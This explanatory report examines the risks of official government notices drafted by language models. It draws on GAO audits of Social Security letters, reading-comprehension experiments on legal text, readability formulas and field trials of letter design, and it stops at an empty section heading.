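# Official notices drafted by AI: misunderstanding, misplaced trust and how to audit the text

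## What an official notice does, and how a language model comes to draft one

An official notice is a written message from a public body that tells a named person about a decision, duty, right or deadline that affects them. Tax demands, benefit awards, visa refusals and parking fines are examples. A leaflet on how to claim a pension is not an official notice, because it has no named addressee and decides nothing about anyone's case. Computers have long assembled many routine notices from stock paragraphs. More recently, public bodies have begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to reword, translate and sometimes compose text for the public. Text that a model has written, rewritten, summarised or translated is machine-drafted, even if an official then checks it. The worry is that a fluent draft can mislead its reader through a wrong statement, a missing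 condition, or a tone that hurries people into acting on something they have not understood.

A public body may use a notice to announce a decision, give the reasons for it, demand an action, state a right, or start a deadline. One letter about an overpaid benefit can do all five. The agency has decided that it paid too much, explains why, demands the money back and offers an appeal, and the time for appealing often runs from the letter itself. The legal consequences therefore depend on the wording of a few operative elements: the decision, the amount, the deadline and the way to appeal. An official can safely reword the greeting, but changing "you must reply by 4 May" to "please reply soon" may cause someone to lose a right. The notice is also distinct from the decision behind it, and an Australian court has treated a tax office letter as recording no decision at all.

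### What the reader needs from it

*Longstanding Problems in SSA's Letters to the Public Need to Be Fixed* (2000) provides a usable list of what a notice must convey. It is an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which examines federal agencies for the US Congress. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays retirement and disability benefits, and at that time it issued about 250 million letters and forms a year. The auditors checked whether four categories of automated letter, totalling some 14.2 million items a year, clearly conveyed SSA's decision, the basis for it, its financial effect on the person, and what the person could do if they disagreed. In every category, most letters left at least one of these points unclear. For letters adjusting benefits, the auditors drew a statistical sample from one day's production. For award letters,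 they relied on SSA's own data about how often a faulty passage appeared. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) in the table is a separate, means-tested benefit that SSA also runs.

| Key point | Type of letter | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Social Security adjustment | 80%: cover sheet omits a decision that affects payment |
| Basis | Social Security adjustment | 100%: explanations in an illogical order |
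| Basis | SSI award | 100%: no link between the rules and the amount |
| Basis | SSI adjustment | 86%: no clear link between the rules and the change |
| Financial effect | Social Security adjustment | 86%: no clear explanation of the adjustment |
| Financial effect | SSI adjustment | 55%: timing or amount unclear, or other problems |
| Recourse | Social Security award | 95%: nothing on the need to appeal in writing |
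| Recourse | Social Security adjustment | 24%: repayment options or appeal route incomplete |

The percentages record the judgement of auditors, who had writing consultants to help them set the criteria. They do not measure what recipients understood.

GAO's testimony the same day, *SSA's Letters to the Public Remain Difficult to Understand* (2000), instead describes the first point as the reason SSA sent the letter in one passage. The two descriptions usually mean the same thing, but they did not in the benefit adjustment letters, where the cover sheet acknowledged the earnings a person had reported and decisions about repayment were in an attachment. One woman read on her cover sheet that SSA had overpaid her $607 and that she should repay $2,213. The difference was an earlier overpayment, which SSA explained only later in the attachment.

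GAO's list, written for benefit letters, has no separate item for a deadline. For a tax demand or a refusal with a short appeal period, the deadline should have its own line.

### Three ways to produce the text

An official can write a notice from scratch, but this is slow and the quality depends on the writer. Software can instead assemble a template letter from fixed, pre-approved sentences and data fields, without a language model. According to GAO's *Many Letters Difficult to Understand* (1994), SSA wrote to more than 44 million people a year this way, and the process was almost entirely automated. SSA's programs chose paragraphs to suit the transaction, filled in amounts and dates from each beneficiary's record, and put the paragraphs in order. SSA classed a letter as manual if staff had picked paragraphs or supplied individual data.

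Template letters can be badly wrong. In October 1999 the Social Security Administration wrote to a disabled woman in Massachusetts that she was eligible for Supplemental Security Income, and also that she was not. It awarded her $3,367.36 for March to October, then said that only March was payable. It listed her disability and her living in Massachusetts among its reasons for stopping payment. It also wrongly told her that she would have to reapply to receive any more money. Payments could resume without a new application if she became eligible again within twelve months. More than 100,000 people in 1998 and 1999 would have received a similar letter.

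The letter a model replaces may therefore have been inaccurate or unclear. But a template error repeats, so a single change can correct it in every new letter. Once GAO pointed out the false sentence about a new application, SSA could plan to correct it for everyone by replacing one paragraph. Deeper changes meant rewriting the software and the records behind it, and SSA's plans for some of the clearer benefit worksheets ran to September 2004. A tool that rewords letters without reprogramming would appeal to an agency in that position.

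A language model can be used at different points in drafting a notice, and the risk varies accordingly. The mildest case is rewriting approved text. The measure here is faithfulness, the degree to which the new version keeps the content of its source without material additions, omissions or changes. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes a city manager in Kingsland, Georgia, who gave ChatGPT another county's proposed data centre rules and had a draft ordinance in under a minute. He also asked it to reword an email so that the city would not sound as if it had broken the law. Neither text was a notice, but the second request shows how a change of wording can become a change of substance. If an agency rewrites a template once, a lawyer can compare the two versions, but if the model rewords every outgoing letter, there is a new text to compare each time.

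Drafting from a case file is harder for the model, which must select the relevant facts as well as phrase them. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built such a system for unemployment claims in Colorado, to draft questions to the parties, one step before a decision letter. One model read the statements of the worker and the former employer and proposed topics to follow up. The official handling the claim chose among them, a second model drafted questions, and the official edited these before finishing the questionnaire. In a randomised trial on real past cases, officials rated the tool highly, and its questions were much better than those in the historical record. However, it improved neither quality nor speed compared with officials who worked unaided in the same test setting, though it may have reduced variation between officials.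 If the agency had looked only at user ratings and old files, it would have had good reason to adopt the tool.

Translation differs from rewriting because the official who signs the letter may be unable to read the result. New Jersey took precautions when it translated its unemployment insurance application into Spanish. Tech Brew (2024), a technology news site, reports that the state's generative AI translation tools are internal, so an employee always oversees the output. It also reports that staff first defined phrases such as "able and available", and the difference between "fired" and "laid off", in plain language. U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technology, adds that the project team checked the translations with 15 Spanish speakers from 10 countries. A state can test an application form once and reuse it, but a letter about one person's case does not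 get this kind of testing.

### Why a fluent draft can be false

A language model writes text piece by piece. It assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, based on everything written so far, then adds a likely one and repeats. Training on very large bodies of text sets those probabilities. Suppose a draft has reached the words "You must appeal within". "30 days", "60 days" and "one month" would all fit. If the user has supplied the relevant rule, the right figure becomes by far the most likely, and developers train models further to favour accurate answers. But the model does not have to copy the figure, as template software does when it takes an amount from a database field. An official who is unsure of a deadline will usually hesitate or look it up. A model can state a wrong figure as fluently and with as much certainty as the correct ones around it, because it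 produces them all by the same process of prediction. This is called a confident error. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University tested models on the rules for food aid and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). It found mixed results from web chatbots, with a frequent risk of "incorrect information presented in a confident tone". Its tests used GPT-4o, which later models have long since surpassed.

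### From posting to outcome

For a notice to work, a person has to receive it, open it, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it. A bad draft can do harm at any of these steps, though the 2000 audit mainly provides evidence about reading, understanding and acting, and harm at the other steps is an inference.

Wording has the least effect on whether a notice arrives, unless a model has garbled an address or reference number while tidying the layout. Whether the recipient opens it depends on the envelope or, for email, the subject line, and a friendly "Update on your account" gives no hint that an appeal period has begun. Order and length matter once the recipient starts reading. The woman with the $607 overpayment could have stopped at the cover sheet, left with two figures and no way to reconcile them. When a model adds courteous padding above the decision, readers who stop early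 miss more of what matters.

A draft that reads well can be more dangerous to understanding than a clumsy one, because readers who struggle with a clumsy letter know that something is missing. If a smooth letter omits the condition "unless you have already applied", readers have no sign of the omission. Their felt comprehension (how well they believe they have understood) may then exceed their tested comprehension (what they can correctly answer, recall or do afterwards). Agencies do not necessarily measure either. In *Social Security's 2025 Plain Language Compliance Report* (2026), the Social Security Administration calls the growing number of internal requests for plain language reviews its "best measure of success", but that number measures demand for editing.

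People may trust a false sentence because it comes from the government, or distrust a true notice because it resembles a fraud. The same agency trains its frontline staff to warn the public about callers and writers who pose as officials and press people to act immediately. A draft with an urgent tone and few case details looks much like these impostors' messages. Readers who misjudge a notice may pay money they do not owe, make a needless application or miss an appeal. GAO warned that people who receive unclear letters may miss the recourse available to them. It thought such letters could also lead people to call or visit offices for an explanation, but did not count how many did.

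### How far agencies use these tools

AI is now common in government generally, and the best figures on its use are American. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, counts more than 3,600 uses that 41 federal agencies reported for 2025, 69% more than the year before. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies and a rise of 105%, from a smaller 2024 base. Part of the growth reflects changes in what agencies report. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mostly because it began to list research projects. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage Brookings could establish were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

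These totals cover every sort of AI, from medical imaging to satellites. For generative AI alone, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports a rise from 32 uses in 2023 to 282 in 2024 at 11 agencies. Of the 282, 61% supported internal work, which includes improving written communications, and 15% were in services to the public. The immigration service, for example, was developing a system to translate documents and produce text in other languages. According to FedScoop, a White House budget official told a conference in 2026 that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has over 95,000 users on its own tool. Transformer cites a Gallup finding that more than 40% of US public employees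 used AI at work in 2025.

None of these numbers shows how many letters a model drafted, and few cases have been disclosed. FedScoop's *HHS's reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff 'shortage'* reports that, in the health department's inventory, the Office for Civil Rights lists a pilot of Microsoft's Copilot assistant for "faster correspondence with public". The Department of Labor lists a tool for translating documents and communications, which is not yet in use. At state level, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* gives examples of chatbots, eligibility checks and claim intake, but does not mention letters.

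The federal rules make a proper count impossible. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report "first drafts of documents, briefing, or communication materials" collectively, and do the same for AI that improves written communications. One entry can therefore cover a few emails or every letter a department sends. Agencies must list a use individually if it is high-impact, meaning that its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with legal or similarly significant effect. A tool that only words a decision an official has already made arguably does not meet that definition, and the Labor Department does not class its translation tool as high-impact. California's *Government Code section 11549.66* takes a more direct approach, requiring state agencies to put a prominent disclaimer at the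 start of any letter generative AI produces about services or benefits.

It is also hard to find out how British councils use AI. *Hi, how can I help?* (Stein, 2026) found that all staff at Lewisham council in London have Copilot and that around 500 officers there handle complaints and enquiries. The council would not release its AI policy, and it is not known how much those officers use Copilot in their replies. Neighbouring Southwark has published its policy. *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge* (Eichler, 2026) reports that Wiltshire is exploring AI tools to respond to a growing number of complaints. Outsiders who want more detail have to request the transcripts. Transformer's reporter sent over 150 records requests to more than 120 American local governments, seeking chatbot sessions that officials had used to write laws. A handful returned screenshots, and only Kingsland's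 city manager handed over everything, a total of 1,974 sessions.

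## Reading experiments: how much people understand of legal and official text

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested how well people understand contracts, jury instructions and police warnings. None of these is an official notice, though a police warning comes close because it tells a particular person about a right. Like notices, these texts have legal vocabulary, long sentences, and rules mixed with their exceptions. The findings are therefore a reasonable guide to what makes a notice hard to read, but a much rougher guide to how much of a tax demand its recipient will understand.

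### Contracts

The most detailed recent work comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the lawyer and cognitive scientist Eric Martínez worked with the psycholinguists Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson. Their 2022 paper, *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English text in a corpus of about 10 million words. According to *Objection*, an MIT news article, contracts made up about 3.5 million of those words, and the other texts included film scripts, newspapers and academic papers. The contracts used rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capital letters and centre-embedded clauses (clauses that interrupt another clause) far more often than the other texts.

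An invented example from a benefit letter is "The payment that the office which handled your claim made in March was too high." The reader has to hold "the payment" in mind for ten words before learning what was wrong with it. This gap contains a second one, between "the office" and "made". Two sentences can give the same facts: "The office that handled your claim paid you in March. That payment was too high." Contract drafters often create such gaps by putting a long definition in the middle of a sentence.

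In two experiments, the team then gave 184 people contract excerpts with or without these features and tested their recall and understanding. Lay readers typically recalled about 38% of a legal version and between 45% and 50% of a plain English version, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*. Centre-embedding reduced recall more than the other features, including passive verbs. In *What did I sign?* (2021), an earlier conference paper from the project, people with more language experience understood the contracts better but remembered no more of them, and the legal wording hindered them about as much as it did everyone else.

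Martínez and colleagues conclude that legal text is hard to understand mostly because it strains working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind while reading, and not because the legal ideas are unfamiliar. The comparison partly supports this. Both versions had the same legal content, so the gain of 7 to 12 percentage points must come from the wording. But readers of the plain version still lost half or more of the content, and wording cannot explain that loss unless the plain version was also badly written. Other possible causes are length, unfamiliar subject matter and ordinary forgetting.

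Recall is also a strict test of how well people understand a notice, because someone who receives a real letter can look up the deadline again instead of relying on memory. But the participants knew they were in a study, and a person opening an unexpected letter from the tax office may read it much less patiently.

In a later study, the team gave the same tasks to 105 American attorneys, according to Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. Big Think adds that the materials were twelve pairs of excerpts, each with a legal and a plain version. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal text and more than 50% of the plain text. Their score on the legal version was roughly the same as lay people's score on the plain one. The two groups took part in separate studies, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that plain wording improves a lay reader's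 recall about as much as legal experience improves a lawyer's.

A second group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable, better written and more likely to win a client's agreement. The enforceability rating is relevant to agencies, which may worry that plain wording weakens a document in law, but it reflects lawyers' opinions of excerpts, and courts decide enforceability. *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, a post on the contract-drafting blog Adams Drafting, also calls the study misleading because of flaws in its design.

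After the lawyer study, the researchers' best guess was that legal text is convoluted because lawyers copy old contracts and insert new conditions into the middle of existing sentences. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested this in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*. They asked 200 people, with no instructions about style, to write either a law against a crime, such as arson or drunk driving, or a story about someone committing it. Half the time, participants received all the details at the start, and the other half they wrote a first draft and then had to add more details. Asking for a law made the writing more convoluted, but editing did not, so the results did not support the guess. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's explanation of the same law for foreign visitors, and the laws again had more centre-embedding.

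The researchers compare this to the special language of magic spells, which signals that the words are meant to change the world and not just describe it. An official notice is also meant to change something, such as whether a payment continues. So a caseworker who could explain a decision clearly in person may well use convoluted sentences in an official letter. Participants had to promise not to use a language model, so the finding is only about people's own writing habits.

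### Jury instructions

At the end of an American trial, the judge tells the jurors what the law is and what they have to decide. Judges often use pattern instructions, which are standard wording that committees of judges or lawyers have approved for legal accuracy. In this respect they resemble the fixed paragraphs of a template letter.

Robert and Veda Charrow ran the best-known experiment in the late 1970s, with people whom a Maryland county had summoned for jury service. As Steele and Thornburg describe in *Jury Instructions* (1988), 35 people listened to 14 pattern instructions and explained each one in their own words. The Charrows used the results to identify what caused trouble, including multiple negatives, misplaced phrases, passives and nouns made from verbs. They rewrote the instructions without these constructions and tested the new versions on 48 other people. Comprehension rose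 by 35% overall, and by 93% for an instruction on agency, the law on when one person answers for another's acts. These are relative gains, so comprehension could still be low after the rewrite. For example, a rise from 20 correct points in a hundred to 27 is a gain of 35%.

Steele and Thornburg, who taught law in Dallas, then ran their own test. They rewrote five Texas jury instructions, drawing on the Charrows' findings and on common sense, and recorded both versions on tape. Sixty people waiting for jury service each heard five instructions, some in the old wording and some in the new, but never both versions of the same one. They heard each instruction once, without the facts of a case, and then said what they thought the judge had meant. The researchers had listed the legally significant points in each instruction and counted how many each person explained correctly.

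| Instruction | Pattern wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| New and independent cause | 5.83% | 29.67% |
| Accomplice testimony | 9.30% | 19.76% |
| Negligence | 19.49% | 35.28% |
| Proximate cause | 14.55% | 23.33% |
| Presumption of innocence | 17.37% | 23.33% |

Across all five, the share of correct points rose from 12.85% to 24.59%, according to the article's main text. A footnote gives the second figure as 23.59%, which is probably right because it makes the columns add up to 100. With either figure, understanding nearly doubled, but about three quarters of the law was still missing.

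Participants distorted under 2% of the points and simply left out most of the others they missed. People may leave out a point because they didn't understand it, but also because they forgot it or thought it too obvious to repeat, so this kind of test probably understates comprehension. Other tests give higher scores. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* quotes a review that puts mock jurors' usual comprehension at 50% to 70% and attributes part of the variation to whether researchers use paraphrase or multiple choice.

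Amiram Elwork, Bruce Sales and James Alfini asked short-answer questions instead. They showed 314 paid volunteers in Nebraska a video of a judge reading instructions. For a murder case, the volunteers answered 51% of the questions correctly after the pattern wording, 66% after a first rewrite and 80% after a second. For a simpler burglary case, a single rewrite raised the score from 65% to 80%. The second murder rewrite added almost as much as the first, so a single edit, whether by a person or an AI, may miss much of the possible improvement.

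In an earlier experiment by the same group, jurors who heard the pattern instructions in an injury case scored no higher on a comprehension test than jurors who heard no instructions. Other researchers did find a benefit from standard wording in a Florida experiment, where people who watched pattern instructions did 60% to 70% better than people who had not. Even so, 43% of those who watched them believed that circumstantial evidence was worthless, although the judge had told them the opposite.

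In the first experiment in *Tackling Legalese* (2014), people heard six instructions and answered true/false questions about them. They did worse when the wording had passive verbs or took for granted something they did not yet know. Plain English versions without these features produced significantly better answers. It is easy to take too much for granted in a letter. "Your overpayment remains outstanding" treats the overpayment as settled and familiar, when the recipient may be hearing of it for the first time.

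Steele and Thornburg's article reports two smaller findings that matter for machine-drafted notices. Earlier researchers had noticed a significant gap between what jurors believed they understood and what they did understand. The layout of a text can make readers aware of that gap. When the rewritten instructions announced a numbered list, some listeners made remarks like "I remember there were five things but I don't remember the other two," which showed they knew they had forgotten part of the content. A letter that opens by saying there are three things to do helps its reader notice a forgotten item in the same way.

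The researchers also found that their hardest task was to simplify without changing the law, and they went through numerous drafts. One sentence in the pattern instructions read "Mere presence alone, however, will not constitute one a party to the offense." Their version tells jurors that being at the scene does not make someone an accomplice. This is far clearer, but it replaces "party to the offense" with "accomplice", and only someone who knows Texas criminal law can tell whether the two mean the same thing here. A language model makes many such substitutions in a single letter, and most officials will not notice them all.

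### Police warnings

Police in many countries must tell suspects about their rights before questioning them. This warning, or caution, is short, and suspects have good reason to pay attention to it. In *Comprehending Canadian police cautions*, Eastwood and Snook (2009) presented two cautions to 56 people, first aloud and in full, then in writing, one sentence at a time. After hearing them, 4% fully understood the right to silence and 7% the right to a lawyer. After reading them, 48% fully understood the right to silence and 32% the right to a lawyer. Police recruits did no better than other students.

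The written format looks far better, which is encouraging for letters. However, participants always read the text second, so some of the improvement may come from having already met the same words. They also read it one sentence at a time, whereas a letter usually arrives as a full page. Even under these favourable conditions, more than half did not fully understand either right.

People can misunderstand a legal warning by believing something false about it, not only by forgetting it. Open Society Justice Initiative's *The Right to Understand the Right to Remain Silent* cites a study in *American Psychologist* in which 31% of American defendants believed their silence could count as evidence against them. A person who believes this may talk when silence would have been safer. The same page mentions a Hong Kong survey in which 55% of customs officers did not understand the right as a protection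 against self-incrimination. Staff who issue a text may be no more reliable as a check on it than the people who receive it.

Shorter words and sentences alone do not ensure that people understand a text. Eastwood, Snook and Chaulk (2010), in *Measuring Reading Complexity and Listening Comprehension of Canadian Police Cautions*, scored 44 cautions on five measures, including sentence complexity and the number of difficult words. Only 7 of the 19 cautions on silence met the acceptable level on all five, and none of the 25 on legal counsel did. They then read one of three cautions, of differing complexity, to each of 121 university students. The students understood about a third of the content whichever caution they heard.

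Changes to structure seem to have done more. *A right to understanding*, an article in the Canadian police magazine Blue Line, describes a redesign of the form that tells young suspects their rights. The researchers removed difficult legal terms and cut everything except the key rights. They then deliberately repeated the content of each sentence in slightly different words, and told readers how many rights there were and when each was coming up. Comprehension rose to 80%. An editor shortening a notice would probably cut the repetition first, and a language model asked to shorten it might do the same.

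### Real forms and letters

None of these experiments used a benefit decision, a tax demand or an eviction notice. Court forms are closer to such documents because members of the public have to act on them, often alone. But *The Journey to Comprehensibility*, a study of court forms as a type of writing, finds only a limited number of earlier studies of how well people understand them. Most of those studies concluded that the forms needed substantial simplification, and one that people should not use them without legal help. The audits of Social Security letters did not test readers. Field trials, such as one of a redesigned court summons in New York, mostly record what people do after receiving a document, but a person can turn up at court without having understood the summons.

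Unlike the tested texts, a notice contains the recipient's own name, and amounts and dates that apply to them. These personal stakes may make people read more carefully, or frighten them into skimming for the amount. Experiments with contract excerpts or hypothetical trials cannot show which effect is stronger.

### Plain-language laws and standards

Governments have responded to official text that is hard to read with rules about how to write. The main American rule is the Plain Writing Act of 2010. Under it, federal agencies must write clearly, briefly and in a sensible order whenever they produce or substantially revise a document that people need in order to claim a benefit, use a service, file taxes or meet a federal requirement. The Act covers letters and notices, on paper or online, but not regulations. According to *Plain language*, the government's own timeline, the White House budget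 office issued final guidance on the Act in April 2011. Agencies have since trained staff and appointed officials to oversee the work. The Center for Plain Language's *Brief History of the U.S. Federal Plain Language Movement* adds that the federal writing guidelines influenced international standards.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 24495-1, the international standard for plain language, in 2023. The standard defines a text as plain if its wording, structure and design are so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. A short sentence is therefore not plain if its intended readers misread it. The standard advises writers to evaluate documents by testing them with readers as well as by reviewing the text themselves.

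There is little evidence that plain-language rules have improved anyone's understanding, and the best-known negative finding concerns statutes, which the Plain Writing Act has never covered. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) compared every law that Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 with four other kinds of text from the same years. The laws remained full of difficult structures throughout, and the thesis concludes that attempts to simplify them from above have largely failed. According to *Plain Language Prospects in American Public Law* (Jones, 2013), the American rules are aimed at agencies' regulations and communications, and Congress has no official policy on plain drafting for its own laws. A fair test of the Act would compare what recipients understood from an agency's letters before and after 2011.

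The case for plain language therefore rests mainly on experiments that test its techniques, and their results agree fairly well. Rewriting almost always helps, sometimes a great deal. In most tests, though, readers fail to learn between a fifth and three quarters of the rewritten content, depending on the text and the measure used. An agency that has simplified a letter about an appeal should still expect many readers to miss something.

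### What a readability score leaves out

Testing readers takes time, so agencies and software often rely on a formula instead. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers derived in 1975 from tests on US Navy personnel, estimates the number of years of American schooling that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "You must appeal within thirty days" has six words, with an average of 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade is 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 1.5 − 15.59 = 4.45, so a child of about ten should be able to read it. Changing "thirty" to "ninety" doesn't affect the grade, because both words have two syllables. But if the law allows thirty days, a reader who trusts the new sentence can lose the right to appeal.

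The formula can also give a better score to a text that leaves something out. Suppose people who have already asked for a review do not need to appeal within the thirty days.

| Version | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| You must appeal within thirty days unless you have already asked for a review. | 14 | 21 | 7.57 |
| You must appeal within thirty days. | 6 | 9 | 4.45 |
| You must appeal within ninety days. | 6 | 9 | 4.45 |
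| You must appeal within thirty days. This does not apply if you have already asked for a review. | 18 | 25 | 4.31 |

Dropping the exception lowers the readability score by three grades, and so does putting it in its own sentence, as a careful editor would. An official who looks only at the score cannot tell whether the simplified text has lost a condition, and a language model instructed to reach a certain grade can do so with either change.

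A formula of this kind measures length, which is only one cause of difficulty. It doesn't account for the order of the information or whether the reader knows what an appeal is. Alschner, in *Validating Readability and Complexity Metrics*, argues that automated measures of legal text must reliably capture the attributes that matter for policy, and tests them on laws from before and after redrafting. The usual scores may fail such a test, at least for spoken warnings, since the Canadian students understood a third of each caution whatever its complexity.

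A comprehension test is much better than a readability formula, but it doesn't show whether the text is correct. If a hundred people read the "ninety days" letter and are asked how long they have to appeal, all of them may answer "ninety days", which would be a perfect score even though the deadline is wrong. Steele and Thornburg redrafted their jury instructions until they were satisfied that the new wording stated the law correctly, and only then played them to jurors. Somebody has to check a machine-drafted notice for accuracy before testing it too, because the more clearly a wrong deadline comes across, the more people will rely on it.

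## Field trials: what makes people act on a government letter

In a field trial, an agency sends different versions of a real letter to different people, usually at random, and checks its own records to see what each group did. Unlike the volunteers in the reading experiments, the recipients have real money or a real court date at stake, but the records show only what they did. None of the trials below set out to test machine-drafted letters, and none tested a refusal or a demand for payment. The court summons and the wage-reporting letters do, however, concern duties that carry penalties.

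### A court date at the top of the page

New York police issue a criminal summons for minor offences such as disorderly conduct or trespassing in a park. The recipient must appear in court 60 to 90 days later or face an arrest warrant. In 2015 about 40% of recipients missed their date. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, suspected that many had overlooked or forgotten it because the form was badly arranged. Its heading was "Complaint/Information", and much of it described the offence and the person, including their height and hair colour. The court date was at the bottom, below information about the officer, and the warning about a warrant was on the back.

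The researchers redesigned the form with the city, the police and the court administration. The new heading was "Criminal Court Appearance Ticket". The date and the court's location moved to the top, and the warning moved to the front, in bold type with orange highlighting. The duty to attend and the penalty for missing court stayed the same.

The researchers did not assign the forms at random. Officers carried one pad at a time and, between March and August 2016, switched to the new form when the old pad ran out or a supervisor handed out new ones. The researchers therefore compared people who received one of an officer's last old forms with people who received one of the same officer's first new forms. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. If nothing else changes abruptly around the switch, the new form is the likely cause of a sudden change in attendance. The two groups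 had similar records and offences but differed slightly in gender. Using data on 323,922 summonses, the researchers estimated that missed court dates fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47% to about 41%. The 47% is above the usual 40% because most officers switched between May and July, when people miss court most often.

Most of the redesign changed where information appeared in the letter. A model that rewords a letter may also reorder it, and an official who compares the old and new versions sentence by sentence could miss that the deadline has moved to the second page.

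About 11% of people who received the new form (23,243) gave the officer a mobile number. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either no messages or three texts in the week before court. Without texts, 37.9% missed their date, and with them about 30% did. Texts that mentioned arrest reduced missed dates by 8.9 points, or 9.9 when they also included planning prompts, while texts that only helped people plan to attend reduced them by 6 points. Everyone in this trial already had the clearer form, so even with a well-designed notice, many people still needed a reminder. Those who gave a number were probably also a little more cooperative than average, since people who gave none missed court slightly more often.

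### Dense notices and extra questions

The Earned Income Tax Credit is a payment to low-income workers in the United States, who have to claim it through the tax system. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sends a reminder to people who have not claimed it but whose tax returns suggest that they qualify. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) worked with the IRS to study the 35,050 Californians who had not responded to this reminder for the 2009 tax year. In November 2010 each of them received a second mailing with a notice, a worksheet to sign and a return envelope.

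Overall, 22% of them claimed, and they received $511 on average. Everyone in the trial got a letter, so the trial can't measure the exact effect of a reminder. But the IRS processed a wave of claims after the mailing. Even the version most like the first reminder drew claims from 14% of its recipients, all of whom had ignored much the same text a few months earlier.

The researchers randomised the notice, the worksheet and the envelope separately. The control mailing was already simplified, with a single-sided notice in larger type and a short worksheet, and 23% of people who received it claimed. The table gives the effect of each change to the control mailing.

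| Change to the control mailing | Effect on share claiming |
|---|---|
| Dense two-sided notice that repeats the eligibility rules | −6.1 points |
| Longer worksheet with extra eligibility questions | −4.0 points |
| Maximum possible benefit in the headline | +7.7 points |
| Time needed to fill in the worksheet | −1.3 points (weak evidence) |
| Extra flyer explaining the credit | −3.6 points |
| Headline that four in five people claim | −4.2 points |
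| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| "Good news" message on the envelope | −0.7 points (not significant) |

The dense notice and the longer worksheet together reduced claims from 23% to 14%. Adding information to a letter can therefore do harm even when the information is meant to help, as it was in the flyer that corrected common myths about the credit.

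The extra questions covered matters such as foreign income and citizenship, and the IRS already knew from its records that every recipient met these conditions. In a separate online survey, people who saw the longer worksheet rated their chance of qualifying 7 points lower on a scale of 0 to 100. The conditions excluded none of the recipients, but they seem to have made some of them doubt their eligibility. Cutting these questions was safe only because the IRS had already checked the answers. The same cut in a letter to people who had not been screened would produce mistaken claims. A language model that shortens a letter has no way to determine which conditions the agency has checked unless someone provides that information.

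The headline amount had the largest effect, but people did not respond more to larger sums. Among families with children, a headline maximum of $3,043 raised claims by 13 points, while $5,028 and $5,657 raised them by only 4 to 6 points. Bhargava and Manoli take this as a sign that people weren't carefully weighing the money against the effort of claiming.

### Letters that work whatever the wording

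People who receive Supplemental Security Income must report their wages to the Social Security Administration, because the size of the payment depends on them. Late reports lead to overpayments that the agency has to recover. *Nudging Timely Wage Reporting* (Zhang, Hemmeter and colleagues, 2022) describes an April 2015 trial in which the agency randomly assigned 50,000 recipients to five groups. One group received no letter, and another received a basic reminder. The other three received the same reminder with an added sentence about how many other people report wages each month, one about penalties, or both.

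Over the next three months, 0.97% of people who received no letter had earnings on record. The share was 0.34 percentage points higher among people who received any letter, a relative rise of 35%, and the total earnings they reported were 55% higher. The researchers conservatively estimate that the letters saved the agency $5.91 for every dollar spent.

The extra sentences made no systematic difference, although there was some evidence that they affected the amounts people reported. Wording could still have had a small effect. If the five groups were equal in size, a difference between two wordings would have to be about 0.3 points to stand out from chance, nearly as large as the effect of receiving any letter. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation. For many recipients this benefit is their main income, so any letter from the agency that controls it may worry them enough to act.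 A similar trial by the Norwegian tax authority did find differences between messages.

The sentence about penalties began "If you do not report your wages to us on purpose". A literal reader could take this as a warning to people who report their wages by accident. The researchers used administrative records, which cannot show whether the wording confused anyone.

A more recent trial followed people beyond their first response. McQuillan and Moore (2026), in *Barriers to Benefits*, worked with the Washington State agency that pays unemployment insurance. They studied 50,000 people who had recently lost work, had not applied for benefits and were likely, but not certain, to qualify. Letters on the agency's letterhead explained the programme, the eligibility rules and how to apply. Within two months, the letters had raised applications by 1.4 percentage points, an increase of 85%. They raised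 the share of people who received benefits by only 0.4 points, or about two extra recipients for every seven extra applicants.

The rejection rate also rose among people who had received a letter. McQuillan and Moore conclude that the letters mainly made it easier to learn how to apply, which helped eligible and ineligible people alike. Many of the extra applicants were rejected because they did not complete the required proof of their job search. Washington expects three search activities a week. Some applicants may have understood this rule and decided it was too much trouble, so a rejection is not proof of misunderstanding. Still, an agency that counted only applications would have greatly overestimated how well its letter worked. The tax-credit mailings did not have this problem, because the IRS had already screened the recipients and rejected only about 1% of them.

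Some of the Washington letters also explained that workers earn these benefits through their work, to reduce shame about claiming. This added about 0.4 points to applications, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). A message about how long it takes to find a job had no effect.

### The formality effect

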